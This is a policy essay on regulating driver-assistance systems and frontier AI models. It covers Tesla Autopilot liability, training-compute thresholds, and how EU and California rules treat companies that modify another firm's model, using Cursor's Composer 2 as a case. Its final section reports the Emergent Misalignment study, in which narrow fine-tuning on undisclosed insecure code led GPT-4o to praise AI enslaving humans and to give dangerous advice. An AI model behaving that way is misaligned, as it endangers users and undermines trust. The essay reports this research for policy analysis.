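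The DMV's reasoning also confirmed that Tesla did not need an autonomous-vehicle permit for these features. The advertisements were misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, and the permit rules do not cover cars that cannot. Tesla could therefore comply by describing the driver's role more honestly. NHTSA had also objected that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much, so the change in wording may well help. But complying did not require Tesla to monitor drivers' attention any better or to restrict where they could use the software.

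### The Benavides verdict

A jury in Miami considered both questions. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot limits itself to 45 miles per hour on that type of road, but he had pressed the accelerator to go 62. He dropped his phone, bent down for it and went through a stop sign at a T-junction. His car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

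McGee testified that it was his job to react to a stop sign, and the parties agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida also noted that Tesla let drivers switch on Autosteer on two-lane county roads like the one where McGee crashed, even though the owner's manual said it was only for highways and limited-access roads. The car detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning and did not brake.

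The car had also recorded plenty of evidence about McGee. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", including one on his last drive. Strikeouts disable Autopilot after a driver ignores repeated warnings, but McGee frequently canceled them by putting the car in park and then back into drive.

The judge let the jury consider two design defects, that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it could not handle and that Autopilot did too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share came to $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

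Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company, listed the case as pending when it filed a brief in July. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

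If the verdict stands, manufacturers can be held liable for a bad design even when the system is labeled Level 2. That gives companies a reason to improve their attention checks, but the judgment came more than six years after the crash. To get a deployment permit in California, a manufacturer must certify that the system cannot operate where it was not designed to, which would have addressed one of the two alleged defects in advance.

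### Is a supervising driver enough?

Good arguments support the present line. An attentive driver can correct many kinds of mistake, including ones the manufacturer did not anticipate. Adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping are now ordinary features, and requiring a permit for every version would delay useful ones and take up the DMV's time with cars that pose little new risk. People also misuse phones in cars without automation. One of the plaintiffs' experts in Benavides accepted that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot.

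NHTSA's crash data alone cannot show how often driver supervision fails, because they leave out the mistakes that drivers caught in time. The finding that 82% of drivers braked late or not at all covers only drivers who crashed. If drivers caught 999 of every 1,000 mistakes, the data would include only the one they missed, and supervision would look useless.

Stronger evidence from the investigation is that drivers could pass Tesla's checks and still miss a hazard that had been visible for ten seconds, while competing Level 2 systems used designs that encouraged drivers to stay involved. The protection a driver provides therefore depends on the car's design, which the SAE level does not measure. McGee's case shows that telling the driver about the duty is not enough either, since he understood it and the car had recorded him neglecting it 23 times.

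Supervision may also become harder as the software improves. A driver whose system makes a mistake every 20 miles gets an almost daily reminder to pay attention. If the system makes a mistake every 10,000 miles, the driver may go most of a year without a reminder and then have to respond within seconds. The second system might still be safer overall because it makes far fewer mistakes, but its driver would be a weaker safeguard, and California's exemption does not distinguish between the two drivers.

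The defence therefore works for simple assistance, but for more capable systems it works only when the manufacturer can show that drivers stay attentive. This need not require a full permit, since a manufacturer could restrict a system to suitable roads and lock drivers out after a strikeout for longer than it takes to shift into park and back. An expert for the plaintiffs thought a longer lockout would have prevented the Key Largo crash, although Tesla called this speculative.

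The trade group NetChoice, which sides with Tesla, argues that the court award in Benavides judges a 2019 car by later industry standards and that such awards will discourage innovation. If that is right, it is a reason to set requirements for driver attention checks before cars go on sale, when manufacturers can still design for them.

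## Training compute as the test for a frontier model

A carmaker can avoid California's permit rules by telling its customers to watch the road. Developers of the most powerful AI models have less room to avoid the state's rules this way, because those rules depend on how much computation is used in training. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations is a "frontier model", however the company describes it.

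### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers can use training compute to identify frontier models before release. A company decides how many chips to use, and for how long, before training starts, and can estimate the number of operations from that. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms, and the law needs no separate exemption for them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a report from a nonprofit research institute, calls compute a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks.

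For a language model, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure as in Epoch AI's database. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well under half of California's. A model of this size would cross the EU's threshold after training on 4.1 trillion tokens and California's after 41 trillion.

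The formula covers only the main training run. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. California's compute total includes reinforcement learning and any later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Developers have the figures needed to calculate training compute, but outsiders often do not. When a company publishes too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in Epoch's own checks. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a regulatory threshold. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch still listed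 the model at 10^25 because it outperformed a predecessor that had used that much.

Regulators depend on developers to report training compute accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that none has an independent technical way to check the reported figures. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that some companies may not track the exact figure themselves. Firms that rent out chips could check part of the reported compute. California's failed SB 1047 would have given these firms duties, but its successor covers only developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

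### What the thresholds trigger

| Law | Compute threshold | Company test for heavier duties | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature |
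| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | None | The government, by decree |
| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill) | Over 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending, in two tiers | A Commerce Department official, upward only |

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a model in the systemic-risk tier must assess and reduce the risk, keep the model secure and report serious incidents, though it may argue that its model is an exception. Article 51 also lets the Commission place a model below the compute threshold in this tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton points out that California and New York gave nobody an explicit power of this kind.

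California's law has applied since January 2026. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on a new model and report safety incidents, usually within 15 days, according to the National Law Review. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state its assessments of risks from using its models internally. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts its framework and audit duties in January 2028, according to the engrossed text, which predates the governor's signature.

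The revenue test is meant to protect startups. A committee of the California State Assembly added it to the bill in July 2025 at $100 million, and the final law raised the threshold to $500 million. But revenue, while it shows whether a company can afford the paperwork, is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Suppose an independent laboratory with no product raises $3 billion, spends it on training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and uses the model only for its own research. The laboratory would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so California would not require it to publish a framework or submit assessments of internal use. It would not have to publish a transparency report until it deployed the model.

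### The FRONTIER Act's one-way adjustment

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set similar rules for the whole country and stop states from adding their own on the same subject. Members of both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes as cumulative:

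- Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A large one, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- A very large one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also let a licensed outside body assess its safety measures continuously.

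The hypothetical laboratory would stay in the lowest tier under this bill too. It spends enough to count as large, but it lacks the revenue the bill also requires.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the figures at least every two years and could raise but not lower them by regulation. The bill requires the official to choose the level that best covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, so they would normally be a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the bill does not allow.

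The definition also limits the bill's emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, so the Secretary could not use this power against it, even if it posed the same risk.

### More models cross the line each year

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations and could not rule out another 22. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch's estimate. A company that used the same amount today would probably get a model better than GPT-4 but far behind the leaders, and that model would still fall into the EU's strictest tier.

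For the American threshold of 10^26, Epoch AI projected in May 2025 how many notable models there would be under three scenarios.

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off after the clusters now under construction | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 | About 80 | 528 |

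These figures leave out obscure models and count a base model and the versions built on it as one. Regulators may receive more reports than the number of models counted here, because Illinois, for example, requires a new report for a substantially modified version of an existing model.

Companies have already trained models with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3, from February 2025, and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, from July 2025. It also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but labels that estimate speculative. There may be more than these three, because the public data are out of date. An Epoch summary that includes data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although it reports that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest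 run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 by July 2026.

Either growth slowed or companies stopped publishing enough for outsiders to detect it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers some evidence of a slowdown. It reports that growth in the main training run paused because AI companies ran short of chips and found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch's projected counts for 2027 may therefore be too high, but even its conservative scenario has dozens of models above the threshold by 2030.

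The EU has discussed its own threshold for more than a year. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany had pushed to raise it and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold within months, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

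### Dangerous models below the line

Better algorithms let developers stay under the threshold, even as larger training runs push more models over it. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that a model able to plan a serious cyberattack now takes 10^26 operations to train. A developer could match it with 10^25 operations in about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. If this continues long enough, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train such a model, and regulation by compute would become unworkable.

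The legal meaning of "frontier" has started to differ from the ordinary one. Sexton's memo, from May 2026, lists Mistral Large 3 among seven frontier models. Schwab and colleagues, writing three months later, use compute estimates to place its French developer, Mistral AI, below California's threshold. Sexton's list may be generous, but a California regulator could not act on it, because a model's reputation is not a criterion in the statute.

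Training-compute thresholds also leave out inference compute, which a model uses after training, when it answers questions. A model can use it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, or to try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold regimes and found that all of them measure training and none attaches a duty to inference. It also lists other ways to get frontier capability from a training run below the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of an existing one.

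Extra inference weakens the link between training compute and capability that made the proxy attractive. Epoch AI could not use its benchmark method on OpenAI's o1 and o3, because these models spend so much compute on each answer that their scores no longer indicate the size of the training run. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests measuring both with a weighted sum of logarithms,

S = a log₁₀ T + b log₁₀ I,

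where T is training compute, I is inference compute, and a and b are weights. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, figures chosen only for illustration, using a hundred times more inference adds one point to S, as much as ten times more training. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would then score the same as one trained with 3 × 10^26 that answers quickly.

A measure that combines training and inference compute may describe capability better, but it is hard to use as a legal trigger. Before release, the developer knows the training compute but not the inference compute, which depends on how much each customer is willing to pay for. The same model could be below the threshold when it drafts an email and above it when a customer lets it work on a problem all weekend.

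Models trained on protein or gene sequences fall outside these laws because they use too little training compute and are too narrow. When Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations, it found none. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act cover only models "designed for generality of output", and the EU requires "significant generality", so a program built only to design viruses would not be covered, however much compute was used to train it.

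The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a federal bill reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory (2024), would have covered models designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work as well as general-purpose ones. But it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and no known biology model had reached even a tenth of that. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025, had set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

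### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is supposed to prevent. The growing number of models seems to be a reason to raise it, while better algorithms seem to be a reason to lower it, since they let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. If lawmakers mainly worry that nobody yet knows what the newest models can do, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow, because people have had years to learn about older models.

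If the concern is a fixed ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a nerve agent, then 200 models with that ability would all be dangerous. A long list of covered models would not be too broad, and the compute threshold should fall as algorithms improve. Better defences could make these models less dangerous, for instance if laboratories that sell chemicals screened their customers more carefully, but growth in the number of models does not by itself make any of them safer.

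The American laws mostly describe fixed risks. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, acted without human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or evaded control. That definition does not depend on how the model compares with its newest rivals, so it is odd that the FRONTIER Act allows its compute threshold to be raised but not lowered. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. That is a legitimate aim, but it is not evidence that those companies' models are safe.

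### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this criticism. *Beyond Training* itself concludes that compute is still useful for initially screening for models that might be highly capable, as long as nobody relies on it to govern what happens after training. A threshold that narrows many thousands of models to a few dozen saves regulators a great deal of work, even if it misclassifies some.

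This is a good defence of a threshold with a second stage, such as the EU's. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. But the second stage only helps if officials use it, and the Commission cannot designate a small, dangerous model it doesn't know about.

The defence is weaker for the state laws, because they have no second filter. A dangerous model below 10^26 triggers no duties, and no state official can add it to the category. Since missing such a model could be catastrophic, the threshold should be low enough to cover some harmless models too, especially as the transparency report they would need costs little compared with the training run. The American threshold is instead ten times higher than the EU's. Lowering it would put more work on small developers, though that matters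 less where the heaviest duties apply only to large companies.

### Testing capability instead

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, defines a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities rather than by a compute figure. It tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, then decides how capable a model must be to qualify. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

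This approach can cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking. Keeping the benchmark secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the line. But a company cannot work out its own status as it could with 6ND. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Two months later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The article's title describes the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes covered models as general-purpose ones that match or exceed today's most advanced. If that is accurate, narrow biology models are outside this category too.

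Vagueness does limited damage while the scheme remains voluntary. If the government added fines, a company could reasonably object that it could not tell whether the rules applied. Another federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would have a cabinet secretary consult developers and outside experts, set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation, and then designate the models and developers covered. Companies would then know whether they were covered, though designation would cause some delay. Sexton also favours capability-based definitions that federal experts can revise.

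Unlike a compute threshold, a capability test cannot trigger duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the parameters from theft, because someone has to at least partly train a model before anyone can test it. The test result also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose the threshold is a 60% success rate on a set of hacking tasks. A model might solve 45% of them with one attempt at each task and 75% with a hundred attempts. A developer that wanted to avoid the category would allow only one attempt, so the law would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of inference compute.

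### Looking at the company

A law could also base its threshold on the developer rather than the model. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists revenue and number of users among the alternatives to compute. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball includes a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year and counting the users of affiliated companies. A company knows how many users it has, and adopting a better algorithm will not bring it below the threshold.

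User numbers are a reasonable proxy for harms that grow with popularity, such as bad medical advice, but a poor one for catastrophic misuse, which may require only one customer. The laboratory in the earlier example has no users, and its $3 billion budget is more informative. Research spending appears in a company's accounts and covers experiments, reinforcement learning and models the company never releases.

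The FRONTIER Act measures spending only after a developer has crossed 10^26 operations, and only together with revenue. If spending alone were enough, the law would cover the laboratory even if it trained an equally capable model with half the compute. It would also cover some companies that spend a billion dollars on harmless AI, such as film recommendations, unless they could apply for an exemption. A spending test would still miss a small firm with a dangerous biology model. Covering that firm would require a test of the model's capability or purpose.

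## Composer 2 and the duties of those who modify a model

A compute threshold is easiest to apply when one company trains a model from start to finish. Often, though, one company trains a base model and publishes its weights, and another continues the training and sells the result. The law then has to specify whose operations count toward the threshold and which company is responsible for the finished model.

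### One model, two companies

Anysphere, the San Francisco startup that makes the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. The model searches a customer's files, edits code and runs commands, often for many steps in a row. Reports soon followed that Anysphere had built it on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, adding that Anysphere used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

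The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of further training. Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the finished model scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor and 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

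Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the base model. The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the pretraining compute. If that is right, Cursor's share of the total was probably above three quarters, because its reinforcement learning added compute beyond pretraining.

Composer 2.5, built on the same base, followed on 18 May. *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai (2026), puts Cursor's own share of the compute at 85%. SpaceX then bought Anysphere for $60 billion in stock, and the startup became a wholly owned subsidiary on 14 August (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*).

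### Europe's one-third rule

The EU AI Act anticipates that companies will modify each other's general-purpose models, but it does not specify when the modifier becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test. A downstream modifier, someone who changes a model that another organisation made, becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses

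M > B/3,

where M is the compute used for the modification and B is the compute used to train the original model.

The Commission chose a ratio because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters takes a hundred times as much compute as fine-tuning one with a billion parameters on the same number of tokens, and a fixed limit would count the larger model's fine-tuning as a much bigger modification. Training compute is usually approximated as six operations per parameter per token, so the number of parameters cancels out of the ratio. In ordinary training, a modifier therefore crosses the line when it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

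Modifiers often do not know B. If they cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed figure instead. For a base model in the systemic-risk tier, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The Commission uses 10^23 here because it generally regards a model that generates language as general-purpose above that level.

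That second figure is very low. If a developer trained a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations, a modifier who knows this can add 2 × 10^24 before becoming a provider, while one who has no way of knowing reaches the limit at a sixtieth of that amount. A base developer that keeps its compute secret therefore leaves its customers with the lower limit, unless they can find the parameter and token counts and estimate the compute themselves.

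The modifier's duties are light if the base is an ordinary general-purpose model. The modifier must document its changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, but only for the training it added. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. The Commission expects the modifier to add to the base model's documentation. However, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier, so there may be no documentation to add to.

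If the base model is in the systemic-risk tier, a modifier who crosses the one-third threshold also enters that tier, takes on all its duties, and must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

### When the original developer makes the changes

The one-third rule does not apply to the company that made the base. The European Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after its large pretraining run begins, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Moonshot had done Cursor's training itself, at three times the compute of the base, the Commission would not have counted the result as a new model. Moonshot would have had to update its documentation, track the cumulative compute and notify the Commission once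 the total was going to pass 10^25.

This is mostly sensible, because the original provider already has duties for the model, but it can affect deadlines. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, a few weeks before the Act's duties began for new general-purpose models, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes building the later model of the same name by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion further tokens. Moonshot could argue that K2.5 is still the older model, with the later deadline. The Commission could answer that 15 trillion tokens is a large pretraining run in its own right.

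Modifications by different companies can also add up. Suppose four companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute already spent on it. The total grows to 1.3⁴, or almost 2.9 times the original. If regulators measure each step separately, none of the four becomes a provider, even though together they have used nearly twice the compute of the base model.

### How much compute went into Composer 2

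Neither company has published a compute total for the base, but the figures needed for a rough estimate are public. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, so about 32 billion parameters are active at a time and only these count in the formula. (Using all 1.04 trillion would inflate the estimate 32-fold and wrongly put the base above California's threshold.)

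Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's guide and a weaker source than the two companies' papers. Training on that many tokens took 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24, operations. The further 15 trillion tokens for K2.5 took nearly as many again. The base took between 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations, depending on whether Robinson's "base" includes both runs. This estimate excludes Moonshot's reinforcement learning.

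| Operations | If the base took 3 × 10^24 | If the base took 6 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| EU limit for a modifier (a third of the base) | 1 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Cursor's training for Composer 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2 in total | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Cursor's training for Composer 2.5 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 in total | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |

Cursor added three times as much compute as was used to train the base model, which is nine times the EU threshold ratio. This result does not depend on the base's absolute size, and it would hold even if Robinson's figure were far off. Cursor would fall below the threshold only if the base accounted for at least three quarters of the total compute instead of one quarter.

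When the Commission published the one-third rule in July 2025, it wrote that few modifications might meet the criterion at that time and called the rule "primarily forward-looking". Eight months later, Composer 2 exceeded the threshold by a wide margin.

The total also seems to put Composer 2 in the systemic-risk tier. Kimi K2.5 was probably below 10^25 operations, so the special rule for modifying a systemic-risk model does not apply. But the Act presumes systemic risk for any general-purpose model whose "cumulative" training compute exceeds 10^25, and "cumulative" most naturally includes the base model's compute. On that reading, both the low and high estimates for Composer 2 exceed the threshold. If only Cursor's own training counted, the low estimate would fall just short and the high one would still exceed it. Cursor could argue that its model is an exception, but the duties would apply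 while the Commission considered this.

### Is a coding model general-purpose?

All of this assumes that Composer 2 is a general-purpose model. It easily meets the European Commission's indicative test, which requires more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, because the Commission counts code as text. A model that passes is still excluded if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models that only transcribe speech or play chess.

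Cursor could support such an argument with its *Composer 2 Technical Report*, which describes the model as specialised "entirely on coding ability". But the report also mentions answering questions, writing plans and monitoring long-running jobs among the model's uses, and Composer 2 began as a general model. Programming is also much broader than transcription, since people write programs for almost everything. Cursor would probably lose, though nobody can be certain until a regulator or court has considered a model like this.

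To count as a provider, a company must also place the model on the EU market. According to the Commission, a company that builds its own model into a system and offers that system in the EU has placed the model on the market. It therefore makes little difference that Cursor keeps Composer's weights and sells access to it inside its own product. Cursor would have to stop offering Composer to customers in the EU to avoid meeting this condition. If Moonshot had clearly barred its model from the EU and Cursor had sold a product built on it there anyway, Cursor could have become the provider of the unmodified base model too.

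### Whose compute counts in California

Two clauses of California's SB 53 are hard to reconcile. Under the first, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, compute used for both the original training run and any significant changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. The second defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass that threshold.

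In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) takes the first clause to mean that a modifier must add the base model's compute to its own. His example is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough model for customer service, it might become a frontier developer, although its business is renting out homes. Alibaba did not disclose the compute it used for Qwen, so Airbnb and regulators might not know whether the total had passed 10^26.

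The law firm Cooley is more cautious in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), noting that modifications could push a model over the threshold and advising companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also describes the count as cumulative but does not settle whether one company's total can include training done by another.

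Curl's reading is hard to reconcile with the second clause. A company that downloads a model has not used the compute that someone else trained it with. If the base model's compute always counted, anyone who trained a frontier model would have used enough compute, and the words "has used" would add nothing to the definition. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant.

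The narrower reading seems better because it gives both clauses a purpose. Counting work on a "preceding foundation model" stops a developer from splitting its own training into two runs of 6 × 10^25 and declaring each one too small. The words about what the person has used keep other people's training out of the total. A court could still hold that the whole cumulative count applies, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the technical specification for a frontier model.

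| Who did the training | If the base always counts | If only the person's own compute counts |
|---|---|---|
| One company trains a base with 6 × 10^25 and adds 6 × 10^25 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| A travel company lightly fine-tunes another firm's model of 2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| A company adds 4 × 10^25 to another firm's base of 8 × 10^25 | Frontier developer | Neither company is a frontier developer |
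| Cursor trains Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 | Not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |

Counting the base model's compute means the rule covers the travel company, even though it changes the model very little. Leaving that compute out means no one has duties for the finished model in the third case, even though it took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and would be a frontier model on a cumulative count.

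In December 2025, Curl named Cursor as a company that might escape the law by fine-tuning open-weight models. Cursor released Composer 2 three months later. The dispute over the two clauses does not change the result for Composer 2, because even the high estimate of 2.4 × 10^25 operations is less than a quarter of California's threshold. Composer 2.5 is also below the threshold. The estimate for the base would have to be more than four times too low for Composer 2 to exceed it.

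SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere does not change this. California counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a frontier developer is "large", so Anysphere now easily passes the $500 million test. But the definition of a frontier developer has no similar rule for affiliates' compute, and revenue matters only once a company has trained a frontier model.

A later model may well qualify as a frontier model. When Cursor launched Composer 2.5, it announced that it and SpaceXAI were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the new model would use 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations. Because it isn't built on another company's model, both readings of SB 53 give the same result. The law covers anyone who has started to train a frontier model, so some duties may already apply to whichever company is legally doing the training.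 Cursor could still argue that its model is not "designed for generality of output", which California requires of a foundation model.

New York's RAISE Act will not resolve the ambiguity, because the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies both California clauses almost word for word.

It is also unclear who must report on a model that someone else modifies after release. Developers in both states must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. *More on SB 53*, from the newsletter outofcontrol, points out that the California provision does not specify who must have made the modification. Since the duty begins when a frontier developer deploys the new version, the provision probably does not require the original developer to report on a version that a third party releases. But on the narrower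 reading of the definitions, the third party does not have to report on it either.

### A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour

The EU's ratio and California's total both use compute to measure how much a modification matters, but fine-tuning experiments show that compute is a poor measure. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all about programming, in which a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

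The researchers then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some praised the idea of AI enslaving humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions, so 20% is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use.

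One of the controls is especially relevant to compute thresholds. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The two fine-tuning runs used the same code and practically the same compute, but the model trained with the changed requests showed almost no wider misalignment.

The amounts of compute were also tiny. If the 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens, the set totaled 3 million tokens. For a base trained on 15 trillion tokens, the EU limit would be 5 trillion, more than 1.6 million times as many.

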